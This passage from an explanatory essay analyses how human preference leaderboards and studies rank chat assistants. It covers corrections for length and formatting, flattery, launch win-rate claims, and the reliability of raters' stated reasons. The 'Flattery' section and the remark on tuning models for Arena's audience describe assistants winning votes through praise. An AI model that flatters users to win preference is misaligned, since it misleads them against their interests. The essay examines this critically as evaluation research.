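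Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. By 2026, Arena's annualized revenue was $100 million. Scale AI, which also has a commercial interest, addresses some of the same criticisms in its policies for Showdown. It shares the votes behind the ranking with no one outside the company, withholds similar data for 60 days, and announces removals at least 30 days ahead. Because the votes are private, outsiders can't check the ranking.

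A developer can also gain real votes by tuning a model for Arena's audience. In April 2025, Arena changed its policies after confusion over a Llama 4 model from Meta, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). In a sample ranking from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick scores six points above Gemini 2.5 Flash. In November 2026, the ordinary version of Maverick ranked 260th and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 161st. The two rankings come from different times and may use different settings, but the contrast suggests that a high score for one version is weak evidence of how well another with nearly the same name will do.

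### Correcting for length, formatting and waiting time

Developers who want more votes can make replies longer or better formatted without making them more accurate. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started Arena, showed that the ranking changed after a correction for length and formatting. Scale AI uses the same approach and adds three terms to its regression:

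d × (difference in tokens) + e × (difference in formatting) + f × (difference in loading time)

Each difference is the left reply's value minus the right's. Formatting is the number of Markdown elements, such as headings and list items. If longer replies tend to win across all the assistants, d is positive, and the regression attributes part of a long-winded assistant's wins to length rather than to its strength. The corrected strengths estimate which assistant would win if both replies had the same length, formatting and loading time.

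In Showdown, all three coefficients were positive. Some of the changes in rank were large:

| Assistant | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Assistants can share a rank here, because Scale AI counts only the rivals that are clearly ahead.

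o3's case is a good argument for correcting. It often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, which made its replies look worse for a reason unrelated to their content. A company that adds its own formatting would want to know how o3 does without this handicap.

The correction for loading time is harder to defend. Users tended to prefer the slower reply, and Scale AI suggests they took a longer wait as a sign of thoroughness. But slower assistants may also have written better replies. Versions of Claude with extended thinking, which work through a problem before answering, beat the ordinary versions on difficult questions. A correction for loading time takes away some of the credit for that improvement. This isn't a correction for style, though users who dislike waiting might welcome it.

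### Why two studies disagree about length

Longer replies won more often in Showdown, but more verbose answers were slightly less likely to win in HUMAINE.

In Showdown, a reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival wins 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter wins 20%. These rates don't add up to 100%, probably because of ties. If it makes no difference which side a reply appears on, the other 13% of comparisons are ties, and the longer reply wins 77% of the rest. But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, a very large difference. If the log-odds of winning rise steadily with length, a reply 200 tokens longer would win only about 53% of the comparisons that aren't ties.

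Some of Showdown's pattern could come from better assistants writing longer replies, which would then win often even if nobody cared about length. This can't be the whole explanation, because Scale AI still found a preference for length in the regression that accounts for each assistant's strength.

The disagreement more likely comes from how much people read before judging. A Showdown user compares one pair of replies and may welcome the extra detail. A HUMAINE participant reads two conversations side by side, for a median of six turns. At 500 tokens per reply, that is 6,000 tokens, and a consistently thorough assistant may become tiresome. The same person could then prefer the longer reply at each turn but the briefer assistant at the end.

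The studies may also measure different things. A full recipe and a page of repetition can have the same token count, but people usually call only the repetition verbose. The users also differ. Showdown's users lived all over the world and had a median age of 31, with only 7.4% over 55, while HUMAINE recruited in Britain and the United States and corrected for age. About 12% of Showdown's prompts were about coding, where a longer reply may just contain more of the program.

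Researchers could find out which explanation is right by counting tokens the same way in both studies and comparing first replies from the same pairs of assistants. The two companies would need to cooperate, because neither releases all of its data. A single new study could instead ask the same people for a verdict after every turn and again at the end, and check whether the preference for length reverses.

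### When a correction removes quality

A length correction can penalize an assistant for adding useful content. In the dinner example, A's reply is longer than B's because it adds short recipes to the menu, and the rater prefers it for those recipes. A regression that uses only token counts can't distinguish the recipes from padding.

Suppose A's replies average 500 tokens longer than its rivals' and all the extra text is useful. If length has as steep an effect in the regression as Showdown's raw percentages imply, the correction would lower A's rating by about 52 points, roughly the gap between first and seventh place on Showdown. Scale AI's actual coefficient may well be smaller, because the regression also accounts for model strength, formatting and loading time.

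Leaving a ranking uncorrected for style can also be a mistake, because if users reward padding, developers have a reason to pad. A service should therefore publish both rankings. The uncorrected ranking shows what users chose, and the corrected one shows how much of each assistant's lead is associated with measurable features of style. A large difference between them doesn't by itself show which ranking better reflects quality.

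An experiment could show whether a correction for length is justified for a given set of users. Researchers would prepare two longer versions of each of one assistant's replies, one with added information and the other padded to the same length with nothing new. The correction is justified if users prefer the padded version to the original, but if they prefer only the version with more information, it removes something they wanted.

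### Flattery

Scale AI's regression has no term for flattery, which is harder to count than words or headings. Arena says it has experimented with a correction for emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive than older ones.

In HUMAINE, flattery was associated with 1.33 times the odds of winning across all comparisons, equivalent to a 57% win rate in an otherwise even match. Within models, the odds ratio was only 1.12, or a win rate of about 53%, which makes the association about 60% smaller on the log-odds scale. This is probably because some models both flatter more and do better for other reasons. Stable differences between models similarly explained most of the apparent effect of bold text on compar:IA.

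The smaller figure is the better estimate of flattery's effect, but it could still be too high. Assistants have more occasion to praise people who have just shared a good idea, and those conversations may go well anyway. The figure could also be too low or too high for particular users, since someone who wants encouragement will react differently to a compliment than someone who wants criticism. A fairer test would remove the praise from a random half of the replies and change nothing else.

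Even a three-point advantage gives developers a reason to add praise, because praise is easy to add and closely matched models are often only a point or two apart. Praise is also the clearest case in which users can vote against their own interests. Someone with a bad business plan may enjoy being told it is brilliant and find out only later that it isn't.

### Percentages in launch announcements

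A developer can run the same kind of comparison on its own users and publish the result when it releases a new version. Suppose an announcement says that users preferred the new version 65% of the time, in blind comparisons on live traffic. On an Elo-style scale that is a lead of about 108 points, more than three times the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena in November 2026. Before taking it as evidence of such a large improvement, a reader would need to know several things:

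- How did the developer count ties? If 30% of comparisons were ties and the 65% excludes them, the win rate is 60.5% with ties as half a win and 45.5% with ties as losses.
- How many people voted, and how often? With 10,000 independent votes, the interval is about ±1 point. If 500 people cast 20 votes each, with a correlation of 0.2 between one person's votes, it is about ±2 points.
- What was the opponent? A previous version is an easier target than the best rival, and an old or limited version is easier still.
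- Did the developer test several candidates and publish the best result? With thousands of votes for each, luck adds little, but a candidate chosen for its appeal to these users may not appeal as much to others.
- How did the replies differ in length and speed? If the new version wrote 500 tokens more, and length mattered as much as in Showdown's raw data, the win rate at equal length would be about 58%.
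- Which users saw the comparison, how many skipped it, and at what turn did it appear?

When versions are compared mid-conversation, the old one has usually written the history, which may give it an advantage. If that advantage is as large as in the earlier example, where an incumbent wins 55% of comparisons against an equally strong rival, a new version that wins 65% would win about 69% without the handicap. A comparison at the first turn avoids this handicap, though regular users may still recognise the old version's style.

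People who use a company's assistant every day are also a selected group, because those who disliked it have left. The developer has probably tuned the new version on feedback from those who stayed. Their votes are good evidence of whether existing users will welcome the change. An outside comparison is more useful to someone choosing between companies, and its results can be quite different. On Arena's text ranking in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor 5.2 had the same score.

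## What raters' written reasons explain

Many preference studies ask raters to explain their choices in a sentence or two. Researchers use these written reasons to check that raters were paying attention, to find hypotheses, and to establish what caused the choices. Checking attention is the easiest of the three. In the dinner example, a rater who writes "A's shopping list still has cashews on it" must have read the list, while one who writes "good answer" may not have read anything. Reasons are also a good source of hypotheses because a rater may mention something the researcher never thought to measure. Establishing causes is much harder because it requires raters to know what influenced them, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people do.

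### What Smith and colleagues' workers wrote

The reasons Smith and colleagues collected for per-turn choices averaged about nine words. The researchers grouped the reasons by which chatbot won the turn, then ranked the words in each group with TF-IDF, a weighting that favours words frequent in one text but rare in others. The table gives some of the top 20 words in each group.

| Pair | Reasons for choosing BlenderBot 3B | Reasons for choosing its rival |
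|---|---|---|
| Length | information, detailed, longer | simple, short, direct |
| Fine-tuning | follows, responds, acknowledges | bath, robot, paris |
| Size | relates, hiking, beach | engaging, listen, dogs |

The length pair is the study's best evidence that raters' reasons can be informative. The two chatbots differed only in a minimum-length rule, so that rule must have caused any consistent preference between them, and workers who preferred each chatbot mentioned length. Their reasons also show that workers disagreed about whether longer was better, but can't show whether people liked the length itself or the information that came with it.

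Workers who chose the shorter replies also wrote shorter reasons (7.7 words against 8.9). Smith and colleagues suggest that these workers may be less interested in detail. But it may simply take fewer words to explain that a reply is short.

The words from the fine-tuning comparison are weaker evidence. Smith and colleagues conclude that people who chose the Reddit-only model often did so because a reply contained a particular reference. But that model won only about 190 of roughly 900 turns, and the weighting favours rare words, so much of its word list could have come from a few conversations. For example, "bath" and "bubble" are both on the list and may come from one chat about a bubble bath. Smith and colleagues also cite "personal" as a sign that fine-tuning made the chatbot more personal, but the word ranks higher on the Reddit-only model's list (second) than on BlenderBot 3B's (sixteenth).

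For the size pair, Smith and colleagues found no discernible difference between the two lists. This fits a win rate near 50%, but the analysis combined all six turns and could have hidden a difference at turn one, where the smaller chatbot did much better. They attributed that early lead to its greetings. Reading the reasons from the about 66 workers who chose the smaller chatbot at turn one would take a few minutes and test this directly. If hardly any of them mentioned a greeting, the explanation would look doubtful.

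Smith and colleagues also argue that raters' written reasons support their view that quality differences are easier to spot turn by turn. Raters in the whole-conversation format wrote reasons too, but the paper analyzes only the per-turn ones, so its analysis can't support a comparison between the formats.

### Counting reasons

Counting only the reasons of raters who chose the winner is a common mistake, because raters who chose the loser may give the same reasons as often or more often. Suppose assistant A wins 60 of 100 comparisons against assistant B. Detail is the most common reason among the 60 raters who chose A, with 24 mentioning it, but 20 of the 40 who chose B mention it too. Of the 44 raters who mention detail, 55% chose A, which is lower than A's overall win rate of 60%, so detail doesn't explain A's lead, even though it clearly matters to these raters.

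Word counts also don't show which reply a comment praises or criticises. "Contradicts" ranks third among the reasons for choosing BlenderBot 3B, presumably because workers were complaining about the other reply. Prolific found a similar problem in the optional comments of HUMAINE participants, who praised some assistants as thorough and criticised the same ones for "walls of text". An analyst should therefore record each comment's theme, which reply it is about, and whether it is praise or criticism. Raters who declare a tie should also give reasons, because a tie can mean that both replies are wrong or that both are fine.

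Researchers should settle on the themes before anyone codes the main data. They can draft them from a pilot and write a definition and a few examples for each. If they keep adjusting the themes while looking at the results, they will tend to find themes that fit the result they expected.

The coders who assign the themes shouldn't know which assistant won. A coder who knows that A is the company's new model may read "it got to the point" as praise for clarity when A wrote the reply, but as a complaint about missing detail when B wrote it. Replacing the assistants' names and sides in the reasons with "chosen reply" and "rejected reply" prevents this without making the reasons harder to understand.

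At least two people should code the same sample independently, and the study should report how well they agree after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa does this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find the theme "accuracy" in 10% of reasons and agree on 90% of all reasons. If they had assigned the theme at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44, which is mediocre. When a theme is rare, percent agreement is high mostly because there are many reasons in which neither coder found the theme.

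The share of reasons that mention a theme also needs an interval that allows for clustering by rater. People repeat themselves, so reasons from one rater are probably more alike than that rater's choices. Suppose 38 raters write six reasons each, and 68 of the 228 reasons (30%) mention detail. If the reasons were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 24% to 36%. With a correlation of 0.5 between reasons from the same rater, the 228 reasons are equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and the interval runs from 20% to 42%.

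### Whether people know why they chose

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known example, 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

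A position effect in a chat study would probably not show up in the written reasons either. Few raters would write that they chose a reply because it was on the left, so the absence of such comments is no evidence that position didn't influence them.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why" questions with a plausible theory about what usually causes such choices. To test this, they had 152 students read different versions of a passage from a novel. Leaving out a description of a baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. Because the two groups' answers were similar, the readers' explanations may have come from shared assumptions rather than self-knowledge.

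People can also reverse cause and effect when they explain their preferences. In one study, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a foreign accent and acted warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and said instead that these traits had made them dislike him. Similarly, a chat rater who already prefers assistant A could come to see its replies as clearer and more accurate, and then give clarity and accuracy as the reasons for the preference.

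Nisbett and Wilson themselves point out limits to the case for doubt. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also expect people to be right when the real cause is noticeable and usually causes such choices. A dangerous ingredient on a shopping list meets both conditions, but the side of the screen a response appears on, its loading time and mild flattery usually do not.

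*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings experiment tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. That may defend introspection well, but it doesn't help a preference study much, because the researcher wants to know the causes. A more useful objection is that the stockings were identical, so shoppers who had to justify a choice had no good reason to give. Two chat replies usually differ in ways that could matter.

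*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people know why they choose as they do. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

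About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. This suggests that participants had some knowledge of their own reasoning and weren't just inferring it from their choices.

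The task was much easier to introspect about than a chat comparison, though, because the attributes were listed on the screen and participants reported a general policy after 100 similar choices. A chat rater has to work out which of the many differences between two texts mattered in a single choice. The results suggest it would be better to ask raters after a session how much weight they usually gave to accuracy, length, tone and so on. Researchers could then compare these weights with ones estimated from the raters' choices.

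### Defending a choice one did not make

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two women's faces in photographs, then explain the choice while looking at the photograph again. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, so participants saw the face they had rejected. They reported only 13% of the swaps and otherwise explained why they preferred that face. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that these explanations did not differ significantly from genuine ones in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion.

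In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies and explained half of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the rejected reply as the participant's choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

The headline figure of 91% undetected overstates how often people defended the wrong reply. Wu also classified what participants wrote:

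| What the reason described | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The reply the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected reply shown in its place | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 reasons in the third row clearly justify a choice the participant never made. Another 69 describe the reply the participant had actually chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. These participants evidently remembered something about their choice, so their reasons could be genuine. The 71 vague reasons are useless as explanations and barely work as attention checks.

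Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, perhaps because they assumed it was a fault in the website. Eleven of the 50 objected at least once, and nine others described the swaps in a questionnaire after the task, so 40% showed some awareness. Detection rates depend on how they are measured in other experiments too. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents reported a swap when it happened, but more than half reported noticing one when asked afterwards. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils and found signs that some of those who don't report a swap have detected it. People who learn about a trick may also exaggerate how much they noticed, so the true rate probably lies between what people report during the task and what they report afterwards.

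Participants' preferences in Wu's experiment were also weak. The replies came from an older dataset, and participants agreed with its recorded preferences only 56% of the time. Raters who hardly care which reply is better have little reason to remember which one they picked. Wu could have tested this by asking participants how strongly they preferred the reply they chose and comparing detection rates for strong and weak preferences.

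Language models coded the reasons, and Wu checked their classifications. Two models agreed perfectly on which reasons mentioned a swap, but that was a simple task. Deciding which reply a reason described was harder, and a second group of models changed 13 of those classifications. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so having people independently code a sample would have provided better evidence.

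Wu's experiment shows that people can write a fluent, specific reason that had nothing to do with their choice, so fluency and detail are not evidence that a reason is the real one. It doesn't show that the reasons written in ordinary studies are false, since those studies don't swap the replies. Researchers can reduce the risk of false reasons by keeping both replies on the screen while raters write and by asking raters to quote the words that mattered most.

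### HUMAINE's attempts to predict choices

If researchers knew what drove people's choices, they should be able to predict them. Prolific tried to predict about 50,000 decisive votes from HUMAINE, using measurements of each conversation, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, together with quality scores from a language model. Its models picked the winner about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

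Prolific then tried several ways to improve on this. Having a language model read both conversations and directly predict the winner changed accuracy by about a point, even when the model also had the participant's past reasoning. Sorting participants into hidden groups with different tastes didn't help. Using only a numerical summary of the text's meaning lowered accuracy to about 59%.

In another attempt, Prolific gave a language model conversations along with the participants' choices and had it explain each choice. Prolific turned these explanations into features, such as whether a reply committed to a recommendation, and had a model score the features without being shown the choices. Adding these scores lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Prolific concludes that the explanations were after-the-fact rationalisations.

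These explanations came from a language model, not from the raters. The result shows that a model can invent convincing reasons for other people's choices, which is a good argument against using one to explain a win rate. It doesn't show whether raters' own reasons are true, but researchers could test those the same way. They would turn the most common reasons into features, have people who don't know which reply won score new conversations on them, and check whether the scores predict raters' choices in those conversations. If "more detailed" is a real reason, the replies scored as more detailed should win more often.

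The 66% limit is also partly due to HUMAINE's focus on closely matched assistants. Prolific found that prediction was easy when one reply was clearly better, so the same models would probably do better on randomly chosen pairs of assistants.

### Why 66% and 65% are different quantities

Prolific cites the single factor mentioned earlier, which explains 65% of the variation in participants' five answers, as support for its limit. It argues that a predictor can at best recover this one overall judgement, so the factor's share of the variation limits accuracy. It says the match between 65% and 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

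The largest factor explains 65% of the variation in participants' answers to the five questions. This figure measures how closely each participant's answers agree with one another. It is calculated without the text of the conversations, so it doesn't show how well the text predicts participants' choices. If participants gave the same answer to all five questions, the figure would be 100%, but their choices could still be impossible to predict from the text. The figure would be about 20% if the five answers were unrelated, even though some feature of the replies could predict the overall winner perfectly.

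The two percentages are also on different scales. If each side wins half the time, predictions that are right 66% of the time have a correlation of 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32 with the actual choices. Squaring this correlation shows that the predictions explain about 10% of the variation in choices, which is the figure to compare with 65%.

If the factor explains 65% of the variation in an average answer, its correlation with that answer is √0.65, or about 0.81. Under the common assumption that each answer reflects a normally distributed underlying opinion, someone who knew the factor exactly would predict the direction of the answer about 80% of the time. So even if Prolific were right that a predictor can only recover the overall judgement, its maximum accuracy would be about 80%.

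### The missing repeat study

Nobody yet knows whether the choices that Prolific's models predicted incorrectly were unpredictable or the models missed something. Prolific acknowledges this and plans a test–retest study, in which the same people will judge the same comparisons twice.

The result would put limits on how accurate any predictor could be. Suppose a rater would choose A with probability p each time they saw a certain pair. They would give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If R is the share of choices that raters repeat, averaged over many pairs, the best possible accuracy must lie between

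R and (1 + √(2R − 1))/2

If raters repeated 55% of their choices, no predictor could be right more than about 66% of the time, and Prolific's models would already be at that limit. If raters repeated more than 66%, more accurate predictions would be possible. A rate between 55% and 66% would not settle whether the models could be improved. In the small study of ten participants described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices after three days, which would put the best possible accuracy between 68% and 80%. But with only 75 comparisons, the interval around this repeat rate runs from about 57% to 78%.

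Even a high repeat rate wouldn't show that the missing information is in the conversation. A rater could make the same choice twice because of personal taste or because they remember their first answer. A longer gap between the two sessions would reduce the effect of memory, and giving the same conversations to other raters would help separate personal taste from quality that most people recognise.

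### Styles of judging

To identify the styles of judging mentioned earlier, Prolific sorted 48,864 votes into three families, ignoring which assistant won:

- **Sweep (about 42%).** The answers to the four specific questions all favoured the overall winner, with at most one tie.
- **Focus (about 41%).** Some answers favoured the winner and the rest were ties.
- **Flip (about 17%).** At least one answer favoured the loser.

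Under a finer version of this classification, the 9,681 participants with two or more comparisons were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat a pattern they had already shown. Participants were slightly more willing to use the winner again after a sweep (4.52 out of 5) than after a flip (4.27), a difference that a win rate does not measure.

Prolific describes a sweep as a judgement that one assistant was "just better", but a participant who wants to finish quickly can produce the same pattern by clicking the same side for every question, and would probably do so again next time. The teacher experiment suggests that participants may also decide first which assistant they like and then favour it on everything else. Prolific could test for rushing by recording response times, and for this second effect by asking half the participants to choose the overall winner first and the other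 half to choose it last.

Flips are the most informative of the three, because a participant who prefers A overall but trusts B more has considered at least two qualities separately. But a flip doesn't show why A's advantages mattered more. Prolific also reports that the share of wins between two assistants can differ by 25 to 40 points from one style to another. Some of that difference results from how Prolific assigns styles, because it infers them from the same answers that accompany the choice. For example, an assistant that writes well but is less accurate will win more of the votes decided only by the writing.

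### Inferring reasons from choices

Researchers can also try to work out reasons without asking anyone. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, took about 5,200 pairs of replies from Arena and scored every reply on 29 properties, such as friendliness, length and factual errors. They counted words to measure length and had GPT-4-Turbo assess the other properties. For each property they recorded whether reply A had more of it (+1), less (−1) or the same amount (0). They then fitted a logistic regression:

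log-odds that people chose A = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉

Here φ is the recorded difference on a property and α is its weight. From a weight, we can calculate the chance that a reply wins when it is better on that property and equal on all others. Averaged over types of request, avoiding severe errors gave a reply a 63% chance of winning with human voters, while avoiding minor errors gave it 49%. People tended to prefer replies that supported their own opinions and to dislike replies that admitted limits.

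This method can detect influences that people wouldn't notice or admit to. Hardly anyone would write "I chose it because it agreed with me". But the weights are associations, and they depend on which properties the researchers thought of. For example, a reply that admits its limits often also fails to answer the question, and voters may have disliked the missing answer rather than the admission.

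Li and colleagues also conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo, which had a 76% preference for replies without severe errors. That comparison is biased because GPT-4-Turbo was also used to label the errors. If it wrongly labeled a correct reply as containing an error, it would tend to reject that reply as a judge, and people who rightly accepted the reply would seem less sensitive to errors. The researchers agreed with 85% of the errors it detected, so the bias could explain some of the gap but probably not all. They also excluded multi-turn conversations, so the results can't show whether people's reasons change with turn depth.

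*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) replaces the fixed list of properties with principles in plain language. A language model looks at pairs of replies with the recorded choices and proposes principles that could explain the choices. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests them against the data and discards those that do badly. The remaining list, called a constitution, is scored by the share of the original choices that a language model reproduces when it follows the list.

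A list of principles that reproduces many choices can still be a poor explanation, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying such a list, using choices from PRISM, Arena and a set of instructions called AlpacaEval. When a language model read the whole list and chose a reply, it reproduced 64.5% of people's choices. When each principle got one vote and the majority decided, the figure was 60.7%. The two methods agreed with each other in only 73% of cases, so in about a quarter of comparisons the result depended on how the principles were combined.

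The meaning of a principle also depends on which model applies it. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed 73% of the time on which reply it favoured, while the same model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues rewrote vague principles using examples where they had failed. Agreement between the two ways of combining them rose to 78%, but the share of human choices that a model reproduced from the list rose by only about a point, to 65.5%. Different lists could also reproduce the choices equally well, so a good score doesn't show that people used those principles.

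Clifford and colleagues describe two other successors that change how the principles are found. One uses sparse autoencoders, which break a text's numerical representation into separate features, and the other has simulated people debate the principles. With either method, it is still difficult to infer what caused the choices, because many different rules could have produced them.

Datasets with both choices and written reasons would let researchers compare stated reasons with inferred ones. Smith and colleagues collected both at every turn, and Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference includes annotators' written justifications. HUMAINE has participants' comments, but they are optional, so they overrepresent people who like to write, and Prolific doesn't release the conversations. A useful analysis would fit the regression separately for raters who say they care about accuracy and those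 who say they care about tone. If stated reasons are informative, accuracy should have a larger weight in the first group.

### Planting a flaw

The most direct way to check a rater's stated reason is to control how the two conversations differ. *RankJudge* does this for language models that act as judges. It generates pairs of conversations based on the same documents and puts a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. In one type of flaw, the assistant forgets an instruction the user gave earlier. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, identifies the turn with the flaw and correctly names which of seven types the flaw is.

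Comparing a judge's stated reason with the actual flaw distinguishes judges that understood the problem from those that guessed the right side. Weaker judges relied heavily on one explanation. The weakest of the 21 judges named "evasion", meaning that the assistant avoided the central question, about 42 percentage points more often than it occurred. People may have favourite explanations too. A rater who always writes "more detailed" will seem perceptive whenever detail is the real difference, so a study should plant several kinds of flaw and count false mentions as well as correct ones.

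A preference study could adapt the method of *RankJudge*, which did not test human raters. In the dinner example, the researcher would prepare a good conversation for each assistant, then make a copy of B's in which the reply at turn three fails to account for the nut allergy. One group of 100 raters would compare A with the good version of B, and another 100 would compare A with the flawed version. Suppose A wins 50 comparisons in the first group and 80 in the second. The flaw then changed about 30 choices out of 100. If 48 of the 80 raters who chose A in the second group mention the nuts, more raters gave the flaw as a reason than were swayed by it.

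Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison in an experiment on word associations, dividing the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number it had influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244% across words. In the dinner study it would be 48/30, or 160%. Someone who already preferred A could sincerely count the nuts as another reason, so a figure above 100% doesn't mean that the extra raters were lying. Even a figure near 100% wouldn't prove that the reasons were right, because the people who mentioned the flaw might not be the ones it had swayed.

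The study would also need more than 200 raters to give a precise answer. The flaw changed an estimated 30 choices, with an interval of about 17 to 43, so the ratio could be between roughly 110% and 280%.

Researchers have to decide how similar the two conversations should be. If they are identical apart from the flaw, raters may simply look for the difference and name the flaw far more often than they would in ordinary use. *RankJudge* avoids this by generating the two conversations separately, with a situation in each where the flaw could occur. But separate conversations also differ in unplanned ways. In a manual check of 120 pairs, *RankJudge* found 17 in which the flaw was ambiguous or the intended answer was wrong. A study of human raters should first have several people read each pair, then use only the pairs for which they agree on what the flaw is.
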